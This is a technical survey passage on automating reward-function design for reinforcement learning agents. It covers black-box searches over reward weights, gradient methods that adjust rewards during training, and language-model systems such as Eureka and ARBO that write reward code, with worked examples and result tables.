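| 1 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 7 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 14.6 | 14 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 18.1 | 18 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 11 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 12 | 0.90 |

The slope is still zero almost everywhere, because M changes only when w passes a whole number. But the scores now rise in steps towards the right answer, so comparing widely separated values of w shows which range to search next. The two best scores in the first batch came from w = 7.9 and w = 14.6, so the second batch tests values between them.

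Most real problems have several weights, and two agents trained on the same reward can get different scores by chance. M also has no formula in terms of w, because w affects the score only through an entire training run. Some methods still estimate a gradient, but they need an agent whose behaviour changes gradually with w.

### AutoRL

Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, used an outer loop of this kind to train a wheeled robot at Google that senses obstacles with a laser range finder. In one task the robot drives to a nearby goal, and M is the probability that it gets there. The reward is a weighted sum of six terms: a constant for each step, distance to the goal, collisions, turning, distance from obstacles, and arrival. In the other task the robot follows a path, and M is the share of waypoints it reaches. For this task the search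 set numbers inside the reward terms as well as the weights, such as how close the robot must come to a waypoint to reach it.

The search used CMA-ES, an algorithm that draws a batch of candidate weights from a bell-shaped distribution. CMA-ES then moves the centre of the distribution towards the candidates that scored best and widens the distribution in directions that have brought improvement. Chiang and colleagues trained 1,000 agents, 100 at a time. After choosing the reward, they ran a second search for the best neural network size, scoring agents by the new reward instead of M.

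AutoRL scored 0.90 in training on the first task, compared with 0.54 for a hand-tuned agent, and 0.56 on the second, compared with 0.26. The advantage was much smaller in simulations of three office buildings where the robot had not trained. AutoRL succeeded in 89% of drives to a goal there, compared with 86.5% for the hand-tuned agent, and in 98.7% of path-following runs, compared with 88.3%. The building tests allowed more time than training did, which may have helped the hand-tuned agents because they took longer routes. AutoRL changed the network as well as the reward, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the reward. On a real robot, the path-following agent completed an 80-metre office route three times without a collision.

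In the task of driving to a goal, the search selected a reward of 16.1 for arriving and a penalty of 0.12 for a collision. M counted only arrivals, so a collision lowered an agent's score only if it kept the robot from reaching its goal.

In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) tested AutoRL on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker and a humanoid each had to travel as far as possible, and in the fourth task the humanoid had to stand up. The researchers used two standard deep-learning algorithms: PPO, which learns only from recent experience, and SAC, which also reuses older experience. Each environment comes with a reference reward that combines terms for progress, effort, staying alive and, except for the walker, impacts. AutoRL kept these terms and searched for new weights. Here, f_w is the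 reweighted reward minus the reference reward.

Despite the paper's title, new weights came from a statistical model called a Gaussian process. From the trials so far, the model estimates the score μ(w) for every possible w, along with an uncertainty σ(w) that is small near values already tried. In the usual form of the method, the next trial uses the w with the highest value of

μ(w) + κσ(w)

where κ controls how strongly the rule favours unexplored values. Suppose one w has an estimated score of 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.02, and another has 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.20. At κ = 1 the totals are 0.82 and 0.90, so the program tries the less certain one.

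Faust and colleagues compared AutoRL with two baselines that used the reference reward. One baseline, like AutoRL, kept the default learning settings. The other searched for better values of settings such as the learning rate and discount factor. This search and AutoRL's could each train up to 1,000 agents, so AutoRL did not outperform the tuned baseline simply by having more attempts.

When M was distance or height, tuning the reward beat tuning the learning settings on all four tasks with SAC, but only on the walker and the travelling humanoid with PPO. The margins were fairly small on the simpler tasks. On the travelling humanoid, the SAC agent with a tuned reward went 489% farther than the one with tuned learning settings. The paper also reports a 64% gain on this task without naming the learner or the baseline. The figure's place in the text suggests that it compares PPO agents, again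 with tuned learning settings as the baseline.

The weights depended on the learner. For the travelling humanoid, with the same task and metric, the weight on impacts was 0.37 times the weight on speed with SAC and 4.3 times with PPO. This fits the argument that the best reward depends on the learner's limits, but other weights might have scored just as well.

The standing task shows why the search needs a graded metric. The humanoid counts as standing at a height of about 1.4 metres, which few agents reached. Many got stuck at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, where they had probably learned to sit up or rise onto one knee. If M were 1 for standing and 0 otherwise, all these agents would score 0, and the graph would be flat, as in the first flower-bed example. Faust and colleagues therefore used height as the metric. Chiang and colleagues could use a yes-or-no metric for driving to a goal because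 some goals were close enough for a poor agent to reach.

Choosing a simple metric such as distance did not reduce performance much. Humanoids tuned for distance went farther than those tuned for the reference reward. On the other tasks, the two kinds of tuning gave similar results, though the agents sometimes moved in visibly different ways.

### Tuning the reward and the learner together

AutoRL tuned the reward while holding the learning algorithm's settings fixed. But Booth and colleagues had found that a reward's rank under one discount factor or learning rate does little to predict its rank under another. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, mapped this dependence in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft-landing simulator. They paired one reward weight with one learning setting and trained ten PPO agents for every combination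 of 100 values of each.

The best weight for distance to the landing pad changed a lot with the learning settings. The best weight for velocity changed less, and the weight for tilting hardly mattered. In some places, a small change in a weight made successful training fail, much like the jump at w = 2. Some reward weights gave poor results with every learning setting tested.

The researchers then used an algorithm called DEHB to search for reward weights and learning settings together. DEHB creates a new candidate by taking an existing one and adding part of the difference between two others. For example, it might combine flower penalties of 9, 12 and 10 to get 9 + 0.5(12 − 10) = 10. To save training time, DEHB starts with short trials. If full training takes 9 million steps, it trains many candidates for 1 million, then promising ones for 3 million, and only the best of those for all 9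 million.

Short trials work well if candidates that start badly also finish badly. Faust and colleagues saw some exceptions, where agents with tuned rewards reached their best performance only very late in training. A search that relied on short trials might have discarded those rewards.

Dierkes and colleagues ran every search five times. They retrained the best configuration from each search ten times with new random seeds, took the median of the ten scores, and then took the median across the five searches. In the table, the Ant and Humanoid scores are based on distance, and the Wipe score is based on how much dirt a robot arm removes from a tabletop. The Lunar Lander score is based on landing time, so lower is better.

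| Task and learner | Baseline | Reward tuned | Learning settings tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 3273 | 5284 | 4881 | 6033 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4196 | 4464 | 4826 | 5433 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |
| Ant, PPO | 6785 | 6706 | 8111 | 8049 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |

Tuning both the reward and the learning settings gave clearly the best results on Humanoid. On Wipe, where the maximum is 142, tuning only the learning settings achieved 31 of the 35 points gained by tuning both. Neither kind of tuning was consistently better on its own, so a designer can't easily predict which one a new task needs. Dierkes and colleagues recommend tuning both as standard practice. In two rows, tuning only the reward gave slightly worse results than tuning neither, which can happen when a search selects parameters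 using noisy scores.

A simpler version of the method used DEHB to tune the learning settings but drew the reward weights at random. With SAC, this version scored 5913 on Humanoid and 134 on Wipe, close to the full method's 6033 and 136. For these two tasks, trying many reward weights seems to have mattered more than how the search chose them. The difference was larger for PPO on Humanoid, where the simpler version scored 5112 and the full method 5433.

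For SAC on Humanoid and Ant, the search also set an overall scale α, so the agent trained on α(R + f_w). The scale does not change the ranking of policies, but it affects how much SAC explores, so it can change what the agent learns.

Another version of the search subtracted the standard deviation of the score from its average to favour consistent agents. For SAC on Humanoid, this reduced the standard deviation from 12% of the average to 1%, and the median score rose slightly to 6103. On Wipe, it did not improve consistency.

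Skalse and Abate showed that a Markov reward generally cannot express this kind of preference for reliable results. The outer loop can take it into account because M measures the agent's behaviour as a whole. But the search can still select only policies that the learner produces from the candidate rewards.

### Scoring agents in unfamiliar environments

M can also come from environments in which the agent doesn't train. An agent trained in one simulator often fails when friction or mass changes. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched for a shaping function that would make the agent more adaptable. They considered a developer who can train in one simulator but receives only a score from the others, perhaps because clients keep their data private.

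The shaping function is a weighted sum of all the sensor readings and action components. The agent trains with PPO in a standard MuJoCo environment. M is the agent's average return, without shaping, in 25 other versions of the environment, each with two physical quantities multiplied by factors between 0.1 and 3.

The search begins with an agent that has already trained on the ordinary reward. CMA-ES generates 60 sets of weights, and a separate copy of the agent trains briefly with each set. The copy with the highest M becomes the starting point for the next round, and the search continues for up to 100 rounds. The final agent has therefore learned from a long series of different rewards, and training a new agent on the last set of weights might not reproduce its behaviour.

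The researchers tested the agents in 100 further versions of each environment. They compared their method, GERS, with ordinary PPO and with domain randomisation, which trains directly on the 25 scoring environments as well as the standard one. These are averages and standard deviations over five trials:

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
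| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1260 ± 298 | 1674 ± 177 |
| Half-cheetah | 2563 ± 1462 | 4956 ± 1759 | 3992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2155 ± 456 | 2741 ± 511 | 2566 ± 373 |

GERS had a higher average than ordinary PPO on every task and was competitive with domain randomisation, although it received much less information from the 25 environments. The agents usually coped when one of the two physical quantities went beyond the range used for scoring, but their performance fell sharply when both did.

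It is less clear that the shaping function caused the improvement. Even if all 60 copies trained on the same reward, some would adapt better by chance, and choosing the best copy in every round could produce a more adaptable agent without shaping. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running the same search with the ordinary reward as a control. The problem is less serious in the other studies, because Faust and colleagues ran a separate search for the tuned baseline, and Dierkes and colleagues retrained their winning configurations from scratch.

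### When new weights are not enough

The parameters can also describe how the weights of the reward components change during training. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward with three components and sets the weight of each at five points in training, with linear interpolation between them, so each schedule has 15 parameters. A PPO agent trains from scratch on each candidate schedule, and the schedule's score is the agent's average sparse task reward over 50 episodes. Every agent trains with the same random seed, which makes the candidates easier to compare, but the winning schedule may suit that seed better than others.

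All these searches adjust numbers, mostly weights, in a reward whose terms the designer has already chosen. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tests the effect of changing only the weights, using rewards that a language model wrote for a racing game. Even when a reward had produced a poor driver, new weights could almost always make its scores on recorded drives correlate near-perfectly with those of a good reward. The researchers reweighted two poor rewards this way and trained new agents on them. One agent improved, but the new weights were not enough for the other. Agreement on recorded drives therefore did not guarantee that an agent could learn from the reward. If a reward lacks a term that the learner needs, changing the weights cannot add it, which is one reason to search over the reward's code as well.

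## Can the parameters be adjusted by gradients while the agent learns?

Black-box search trains a fresh agent for each value of w and uses only that agent's final score. A program with access to the learning algorithm can calculate, each time the agent updates its policy, how a slightly different w would have changed the update and whether that change would have improved the agent's behaviour. The program then adjusts w and continues training the same agent.

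These methods measure improvement by the expected return on a *true reward*, which defines success and replaces M. The agent must receive this reward during training, even if only rarely.

### Differentiating one update

Let θ be the parameters of the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. The agent improves its policy by taking a small step that increases its expected return on the training reward, J_w:

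θ′ = θ + α · dJ_w/dθ

Here α is the learning rate. Since the training reward depends on w, so does θ′. If J(θ′) is the true return of the updated policy, the chain rule gives the effect of w:

dJ/dw = dJ/dθ′ · dθ′/dw

The first factor is the effect of the policy on the true return, and the second is the effect of w on the policy update. The program changes w in the direction that increases J, and the cycle repeats.

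On the first flower-bed map, the direct route returned −3 − w and the detour −5. Suppose the robot now chooses at random, taking the detour with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the true reward is 1 for reaching the door without touching the flowers. The two derivatives are:

- dJ_w/dθ = p(1 − p)(w − 2)
- dθ′/dw = α · p(1 − p)

The example starts with θ = 0, so p = 0.5, and with w = 1 and α = 1. The update gives θ′ = −0.25 and lowers p to 0.438, because at w = 1 the direct route still earns more training reward. But a larger w would have lowered p by less. The effect of w on the true return is 0.438 × 0.562 × 0.25, or about 0.062. With a learning rate of 10 for w, the program raises w to about 1.62, and a second round raises it to about 2.21. After that, each update makes the detour more likely.

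On this map alone, w would keep rising, because a larger penalty never lowers the true return. Using the twenty maps from the previous section, with detours of 1 to 20 extra steps, would stop the rise. If the robot learns each map separately, it stays undecided longest on maps where the detour adds about w steps, and these maps have the most influence on w. The robot should take detours of about 5 extra steps but not of about 15, so w rises when it is near 5 and falls when it is near 15.

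### Why the policy has to be random

A small change in w usually had no effect on the deterministic robot in the previous section. But a robot that chooses at random becomes slightly more likely to take the detour as w rises, and the gradient measures that change.

The gradient shrinks as the policy becomes less random. Once p has fallen to 0.001, the effect of w on the true return is about 0.000001, compared with about 0.06 at the start. A robot that has settled on the wrong route therefore provides almost no information about how to correct the reward.

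Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, recommend preventing this by penalising large policy parameters or by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the robot's best policy is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w − 2)/τ))

At τ = 1, p rises smoothly from 0.27 at w = 1 to 0.5 at w = 2 and 0.73 at w = 3, but the robot still walks over the flowers 27% of the time at w = 3. A smaller τ lowers that percentage but brings the curve closer to the original jump.

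### From planning agents to learning agents

Sorg and colleagues first used this kind of gradient in 2010, for an agent that plans but does not learn a policy. At each step, the agent uses a model of its world to look a few moves ahead and calculate a score for each action. It then picks an action at random, favouring those with higher scores. The reward parameters determine the scores and the scores determine the probabilities, so the reward parameters are also the parameters of the policy. The program updates them after every action:

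w ← w + α(r·z − λw)

Here r is the designer's reward for that step, and z is a decaying average of how the probabilities of recent actions depend on w. If the designer's reward is high, the update makes the agent's recent actions more likely. The λ term keeps the parameters from growing without limit.

Sorg and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the parameters converge to an equilibrium, which is typically a local optimum. They also showed that a sufficiently flexible reward can make up for an arbitrarily bad model of the world. They tested the method on the worm-hunting bird, starting from the designer's reward. Adjusting the reward helped birds that planned only a few steps ahead but made no visible difference to those that planned six steps ahead.

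*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the idea to agents that learn their policies. A second neural network produces an *intrinsic reward* for each state and action. The policy trains on the sum of the true and intrinsic rewards, while this second network trains only to increase the true return, using the one-step calculation above.

Strictly, the first factor in that calculation requires new experience from the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues avoid collecting it by reusing the old episode and weighting each action by how much more or less likely it has become under the updated policy.

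They added this method to A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and tested it on 15 Atari games with 50 million steps per run. It improved the score in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine. But for each game they chose the best of several combinations of two extra settings, while ordinary A2C ran only with its default settings, so some of the gain may come from that selection.

In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues used PPO on five MuJoCo tasks without tuning their method for each one. They delayed the true reward, giving the agent the accumulated amount every 20 steps. Adding the learned intrinsic reward improved performance on four tasks and worsened it on Ant. They also trained policies on the intrinsic reward alone. Compared with policies trained on both rewards, these did about as well on three tasks, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. Training the intrinsic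 reward network still required the true reward, even though these policies did not train on it directly.

### Correcting a harmful shaping function

Designers often have a shaping function already and don't know how far to trust it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, multiply a given shaping function f by a learned weight z_w, which can differ for each state and action:

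training reward = R(s, a) + z_w(s, a) · f(s, a)

A weight of 0 removes the shaping reward, and a negative weight reverses it. The program cannot add guidance where f is 0, because any weight times 0 is 0.

Hu and colleagues tried three ways to approximate the effect of w on the policy:

- *Explicit mapping* gives the weights to the policy as an extra input. The program can then calculate directly how the action probabilities change with the weights.
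- *Meta-gradient learning* uses the one-step calculation and treats the policy before the update as fixed.
- *Incremental meta-gradient learning* also keeps track of how earlier values of w affected that policy. In full, this requires second derivatives, with a cost that grows as the cube of the number of policy parameters.

The main tests used cartpole, where the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The true reward is −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. In one test, the agent received a deliberately harmful shaping reward of −0.1 whenever it made the pole more upright. Adding this reward directly to the true reward kept performance low throughout training, and so did Harutyunyan and colleagues' method, which turns advice into potentials.

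When the agent could choose how hard to push, explicit mapping reached about 130 steps, while the other two methods came close to the 180 that PPO reached without shaping. When the agent could choose only from a fixed set of pushes, those two methods did better than unshaped PPO, which reached 170. All three methods had learned negative weights, which turned the penalty for straightening the pole into a bonus. Shaping that is always wrong can be as informative as good shaping if the program can discover that it is wrong.

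Shaping rewards drawn at random between −1 and 1 have no such pattern. With these rewards, explicit mapping reached about 170 steps in the first version of the task, and all three methods reached 150 steps in the second.

Hu and colleagues also trained new agents with the weights learned in the harmful test, this time keeping the weights fixed. These agents learned faster than the original ones and finished with better policies than unshaped PPO. The weights were therefore useful even without the particular sequence of rewards the first agents had trained on.

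Separate weights for every state and action are not always better than a single weight. When the shaping was entirely helpful or entirely harmful, the agent learned faster with a single weight than with any of the three methods. The methods with separate weights did best when the shaping was helpful if the pole leaned right and harmful if it leaned left.

### Differentiating the finished policy

The one-step calculation measures only the immediate effect of w, but a change to the reward also affects every later update. Gupta and colleagues calculate the effect of w on the policy the agent would reach if it trained to convergence.

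Let Δ(θ, w) be the policy update. At convergence the policy stops changing, so Δ(θ*, w) = 0. If w changes slightly, θ* must change in a way that keeps Δ at zero. This gives an *implicit gradient*:

dθ*/dw = −H⁻¹A

Here A and H are the derivatives of Δ with respect to w and θ, respectively. The formula depends only on the final policy, not on the path training took to reach it.

Suppose the flower-bed robot trains with a small penalty on θ, so that

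Δ = p(1 − p)(w − 2) − 0.1θ

At w = 2, the robot settles at θ* = 0, where A = 0.25 and H = −0.1. The implicit gradient is therefore 2.5, ten times the one-step effect of 0.25. The difference comes from later updates. If w increases slightly and stays there, each update adds another 0.25 per unit of w and keeps 90% of the change so far, for a total of

0.25 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 2.5

In this example H is a single number, but a policy with 10,000 parameters has an H with 100 million entries. Gupta and colleagues avoid storing or inverting it by using the first few terms of a similar series, so the memory and computation needed grow only in proportion to the number of parameters. In their reported settings they stop after six terms. Six terms of the flower-bed series come to about 1.17, less than half the full effect, so stopping early can bring back some of the short-sightedness the method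 was meant to remove.

Their method, BARFI, learns a reward of the form

a(s, a) + b(s) · R + c(s) · f

where R is the true reward, f is the designer's heuristic, and a, b and c are learned. BARFI also learns the discount factor, with a penalty for high values. This favours rewards that tell the agent quickly whether an action was good.

Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI with good and bad heuristics. In CartPole, the heuristic rewarded the agent either for copying a good controller or for doing the opposite. The score was the number of steps the pole stayed up, with a maximum of 500. In MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the true reward is 1 for reaching the top. One heuristic rewarded the rocking motion and the other rewarded speed.

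| Task and heuristic | Added directly | Used as a potential | BARFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, copy good controller | 498.9 | 9.0 | 487.2 |
| CartPole, do the opposite | 9.0 | 500 | 475.5 |
| MountainCar, rocking | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar, speed | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

BARFI did slightly worse than direct addition on CartPole when the heuristic was good, but far better when it was bad.

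The potential-based results for CartPole appear reversed because the potentials depend on actions, so good advice lowers the values of the recommended actions. The correction from Behboudian and colleagues would address this.

The MountainCar speed heuristic depends only on the state, so it doesn't have this problem. But Gupta and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. That may explain why the heuristic did not help the agent find such a rare reward.

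In a grid world, the true reward was 100 for reaching the goal, and the heuristic gave 50 for each visit to a central square on the way. When the two were added directly, the agent circled around the square. BARFI learned to penalise the square, and its agent went to the goal. The harder HalfCheetah task used four times the usual penalty for effort. Agents trained on that reward made no progress, while those using BARFI did.

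The implicit gradient assumes that the policy has converged, but BARFI makes only 15 policy updates, using stored experience, between changes to the reward. Each round starts from the previous policy, and regularisation helps keep the next policy close to it. The gradient is still only approximate if the policy has not converged for the current reward.

### Short-sight, noise and a moving reward

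The box world from Singh and colleagues is difficult for one-step gradients because it has no food for the first 10,000 steps. The gradient would have been zero during those steps, since no policy could yet increase the number of meals. Black-box search could find the useful reward because it scored each agent's whole lifetime.

These gradients are also noisy, because the program estimates both factors from a limited number of episodes. Suppose the flower-bed robot takes the detour 10% of the time. The other 90% of its walks take the direct route, have a true return of 0, and contribute nothing to the estimate of the first factor. Only these direct walks contribute to the second factor, because w affects only their returns. If the program used one walk for both factors, their product would always be zero, although the true gradient is positive, so it needs a batch that contains both routes.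 Hu and colleagues collect new experience after each policy update to estimate the first factor, which gives a more accurate estimate but uses more environment steps.

Changing the reward parameters w during training also makes the agent's value estimates out of date. If w changes too quickly, the agent has to keep adjusting to a new objective, but if it changes too slowly, the agent may spend most of its training on a bad reward. According to Bahrpeyma, how the speed of adaptation relates to the learner's stability remains unresolved.

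### Gradients without second derivatives

*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) avoids second derivatives by training two policies. One maximises the training reward, and the other maximises the training reward plus a small multiple, c, of the outer objective, which in reward design is the true return. The difference between the two policies gives an estimate of the gradient.

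For the flower-bed robot with an entropy bonus of τ = 1 and w = 1, the first policy takes the detour with probability 0.269. The second policy, which receives an extra c = 0.1 for avoiding the flowers, takes it with probability 0.289. Dividing the difference by 0.1 gives an estimated gradient of 0.201, and the exact value is 0.197. In general, the program compares how much a change in w would affect the reward that each policy collects. A smaller c gives a more accurate estimate in principle, but it also amplifies the noise because the difference is divided by a smaller number.

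Many earlier methods trained the policy almost to convergence before each change to the reward. Zeng and colleagues update everything in a single loop but reduce the learning rate for the reward parameters faster than the one for the policy. If both rates start equal, the one for the reward parameters is about 40 times lower than the policy's after 10,000 updates. The algorithm also reduces c and the entropy bonus over time, so the problem it solves gradually approaches the original one.

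They prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the squared gradient shrinks in proportion to k^(−1/10) after k updates, so halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many updates. With a fixed entropy bonus, the rate is k^(−1/3), and halving the bound takes eight times as many. But the faster rate applies to the problem with the bonus, whose solution can be worse by the original objective. Both rates are upper bounds, so the algorithm may converge faster in practice.

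A stationary point can also be a poor solution. For a fully trained deterministic robot, w = 1 is a stationary point, although the robot walks over the flowers every time. The proof also assumes that the matrix of second derivatives is invertible for every policy, even without the entropy bonus. This assumption fails in the flower-bed example, where the second derivative is zero when the robot is equally likely to take either route.

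In experiments on a ten-by-ten grid, the algorithm found better solutions than several alternatives, including a version with separate inner and outer loops and versions with a fixed entropy bonus. When used to train a small language model to write positive tweets, it also outperformed the standard method of training a reward model first and the language model afterwards.

### The true reward during training

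All of these methods still need a true reward. It can be sparse, and the program does not need its formula, but the agent must receive it often enough for the program to compare policies, as it did in the experiments. In cartpole, an untrained agent drops the pole in almost every episode, so the penalty for falling provides information from the start. In the delayed MuJoCo tasks, the agent received the reward only every 20 steps, but still many times in an episode.

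The gate that opens only after one sequence of 20 moves does not meet this condition. The estimated effect of w is 0 until the agent first opens the gate. BARFI begins with a warm-up period in which the agent collects experience using the designer's heuristic, before the program changes any reward parameters. That heuristic would have to get the agent through the gate at least occasionally, or the program would have nothing to learn from.

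## What changes when a language model writes the reward function?

Tuning a reward's weights cannot add a term the designer left out, such as the penalty for stepping on flowers. An outer loop can add one only if it searches over the formula itself.

### Rewards as programs

*Genetic programming* treats every reward function as a small program and builds new programs from those whose agents scored best on the task metric. A mutation changes one piece of a program, for example by replacing "distance from the door" with "distance from the door, plus 5 on a flower bed". A crossover combines pieces of two programs.

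In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) found rewards in this way. A short companion paper by Niekum, Spector and Barto applies the PushGP system to a hungry-thirsty problem. They expected the search to be most useful when an agent faces many different environments, when its environment changes, or when it has little time to learn. The last case fits Sorg's worms and fish, where the best reward depended on how long the agent lived.

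Most random changes to a reward program make no sense, such as adding the battery charge to the tile number, but the search has to train an agent to rule each one out. Flexible searches over programs therefore needed many evaluations, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automatic reward design methods. A language model trained on large amounts of code can propose more sensible changes and work from a description of the task in ordinary language. The outer loop otherwise stays much the same.

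### One round of Eureka

Many later systems build on Eureka, which appeared in 2023. Each round has five steps:

1. A language model reads the task description and the environment's source code, without the reference reward, and writes several reward functions in Python.
2. The program checks that the code runs.
3. It trains an agent on each working reward and scores the agent on the task metric.
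4. It keeps the reward whose agent scored best.
5. It shows the model that reward, its score, and how the value of each term changed during training, and asks for improved versions.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes the log of one such round on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, in which the arm had to press a button. The model wrote eight rewards. All of them ran, and each was used to train one PPO agent for a million steps. The best agent pressed the button in 89% of its test episodes and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best reward, whose terms included "reach", "press" and "center", and the model used the record of those terms to revise it.

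That record can help the model diagnose a failure. If the reach term rises during training while the press term stays at zero, the arm is getting to the button without pressing it. The model might then add a reward for pushing the button partway, a fix it could not infer from a success rate of 0%.

All eight rewards came from the same model and the same instructions, so a designer who had asked for only one could easily have received a useless one. Some of the spread may be due to luck in training, though, because only one agent was trained on each reward.

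### Setting the numbers separately

A reward with the right terms can still score badly because one weight is wrong. *R** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for the reward's structure and its numerical values in separate steps.

To design the reward function's structure, the method keeps a population of reward functions, each made of separate modules. The language model edits some of them, and a program creates others by copying a module from one reward function into another.

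For the numbers, the language model writes several short programs, called critics, that compare segments of recorded trajectories. When at least three of five critics agree on which segment is better, the method keeps their verdict as a label. It then adjusts the numbers in the reward to fit the labels, using the Bradley–Terry model of preferences:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(G_A − G_B)))

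Here G_A and G_B are the returns of the two segments under the candidate reward.

On the first flower-bed map, the direct route returned −3 − w and the detour −5, so the detour's return was higher by w − 2. If the critics prefer the detour, fitting their label raises w, because the probability of that preference under the reward is 0.27 at w = 1 and 0.73 at w = 3. On another map, where the detour adds 15 steps, the critics prefer the direct route, which lowers w. The best fit to both labels is w = 8.5. With labels for detours of ten and eleven extra steps instead, the best fit would be w = 10.5, which gives exactly the behaviour the designer wanted.

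This step needs no further training runs, because the trajectories already exist. But the critics all come from a language model and may share its mistakes, which voting cannot remove. If every critic has to choose one of the two segments, at least three of the five always agree, so the vote filters out doubtful labels only if critics can abstain or declare a tie.

On eight simulated manipulation tasks, agents trained with R* learned faster and succeeded more often than those trained with Eureka. Later comparisons did not clearly reproduce this advantage.

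### Giving the model the whole history

Eureka starts each round from a single reward and discards the rest. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) instead evolves a population of rewards, so it can keep a promising reward that isn't the best. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that both approaches make poor use of past feedback. Their method, *RF-Agent*, arranges the rewards in a tree, where each reward branches from an earlier one. It chooses the next branch based on past scores plus a bonus for branches it has seldom tried, much as AutoRL added a bonus for uncertainty.

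Even so, the model sees only a few past rewards at a time. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li and colleagues logged a tree search of this kind with 128 candidate rewards. The search never showed 79% of them to the model again. Many of these had failed, but their error messages and the records of their terms might have helped the model avoid repeating those failures.

The ARBO system uses a language-model agent that can run commands and search files. A folder holds the complete history, including the code of every reward function, its score, the values of its terms during training and any error messages. The agent cannot change these results or run the evaluation itself. It keeps notes in a separate file on what went wrong and what to try next. Before each round, it chooses which records to read, then writes a new batch of reward functions.

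One rule remains outside the agent's control. The program prompts the agent to try new designs for the first five rounds and to improve the best design after that. If 20 rounds pass without improvement, the program prompts it to try new designs again for up to five rounds.

Li and colleagues compared ARBO with five methods whose search rules are fixed in advance, including ShinkaEvolve, a general system for evolving programs. All six used the same language model and could try 128 rewards per task. The ten tasks require two simulated robot hands to work together, for example to stack blocks or pass an object. The table gives success rates for the best reward each search found. The "success signal" row shows agents that trained directly on a reward for completing the task.

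| Method | Average of ten tasks | Grasp and place | Stack blocks | Close door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success signal | 0.014 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| R* | 0.640 | 0.339 | 0.352 | 0.580 |
| REvolve | 0.655 | 0.510 | 0.323 | 0.606 |
| RF-Agent | 0.707 | 0.366 | 0.170 | 0.484 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.741 | 0.330 | 0.917 | 0.775 |
| Eureka | 0.792 | 0.527 | 0.529 | 0.972 |
| ARBO | 0.918 | 0.984 | 0.812 | 1.000 |

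The success signal is as hard to learn from as the reward for the gate with 20 moves, and every search found a far better reward.

ARBO's lead over the other methods is large, but the comparison has weaknesses. Each score is the best of up to 128 candidates, all trained with the same random seed, so it may overstate how well the reward would work with other seeds. R* had no public code, so Li and colleagues wrote their own version. The methods also had equal numbers of training runs, but ARBO processed about 27 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) per reward as Eureka.

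ARBO's advantage also depended on the task. When agents had to keep a simulated power grid running for four weeks, those trained with ARBO's best reward completed the most test scenarios, those trained with ShinkaEvolve's completed a few, and those trained with the other methods' rewards completed none. On traffic signals, ARBO scored slightly below the average of the other methods. The traffic metric measures delay, and the simulation provides delay feedback at every step, so even simple searches had plenty of information. On the power grid, a low score gives little indication of what went wrong, so reading the records helps more.

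Removing parts of ARBO gave a similar pattern. On every task tested, removing the past results hurt performance more than removing the agent's notes. An ordinary coding agent with the same task and number of attempts, but without ARBO's framework, matched the full system on traffic but lost most of the full system's gain on the power grid.

ARBO also needs a strong language model. Of five models tested, one without step-by-step reasoning produced almost no improvement. Qwen3-32B, a small reasoning model, also did poorly, especially on manipulation, so step-by-step reasoning alone was not enough.

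### Comparing the methods under the same conditions

Published comparisons often differ in the language model, the learning algorithm and the feedback available. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark in which 14 methods are settings of one shared program. Methods that choose the best candidate in the same way, for example, run the same code to do it.

The researchers compared six methods, Eureka, R*, REvolve, RF-Agent, CARD and RDA, on up to 21 robotics tasks. CARD writes a single reward per round and can reject it before training if the reward fails to rank successful trajectories above failed ones. RDA, the method from Lee and colleagues, has no access to the task metric. It divides the instruction into subtasks, and a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, rates the agent's progress on each.

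Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Every method except CARD trained 40 agents per search. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA did best on the fourth, which used humanoid robots. Apart from REvolve, no method consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty.

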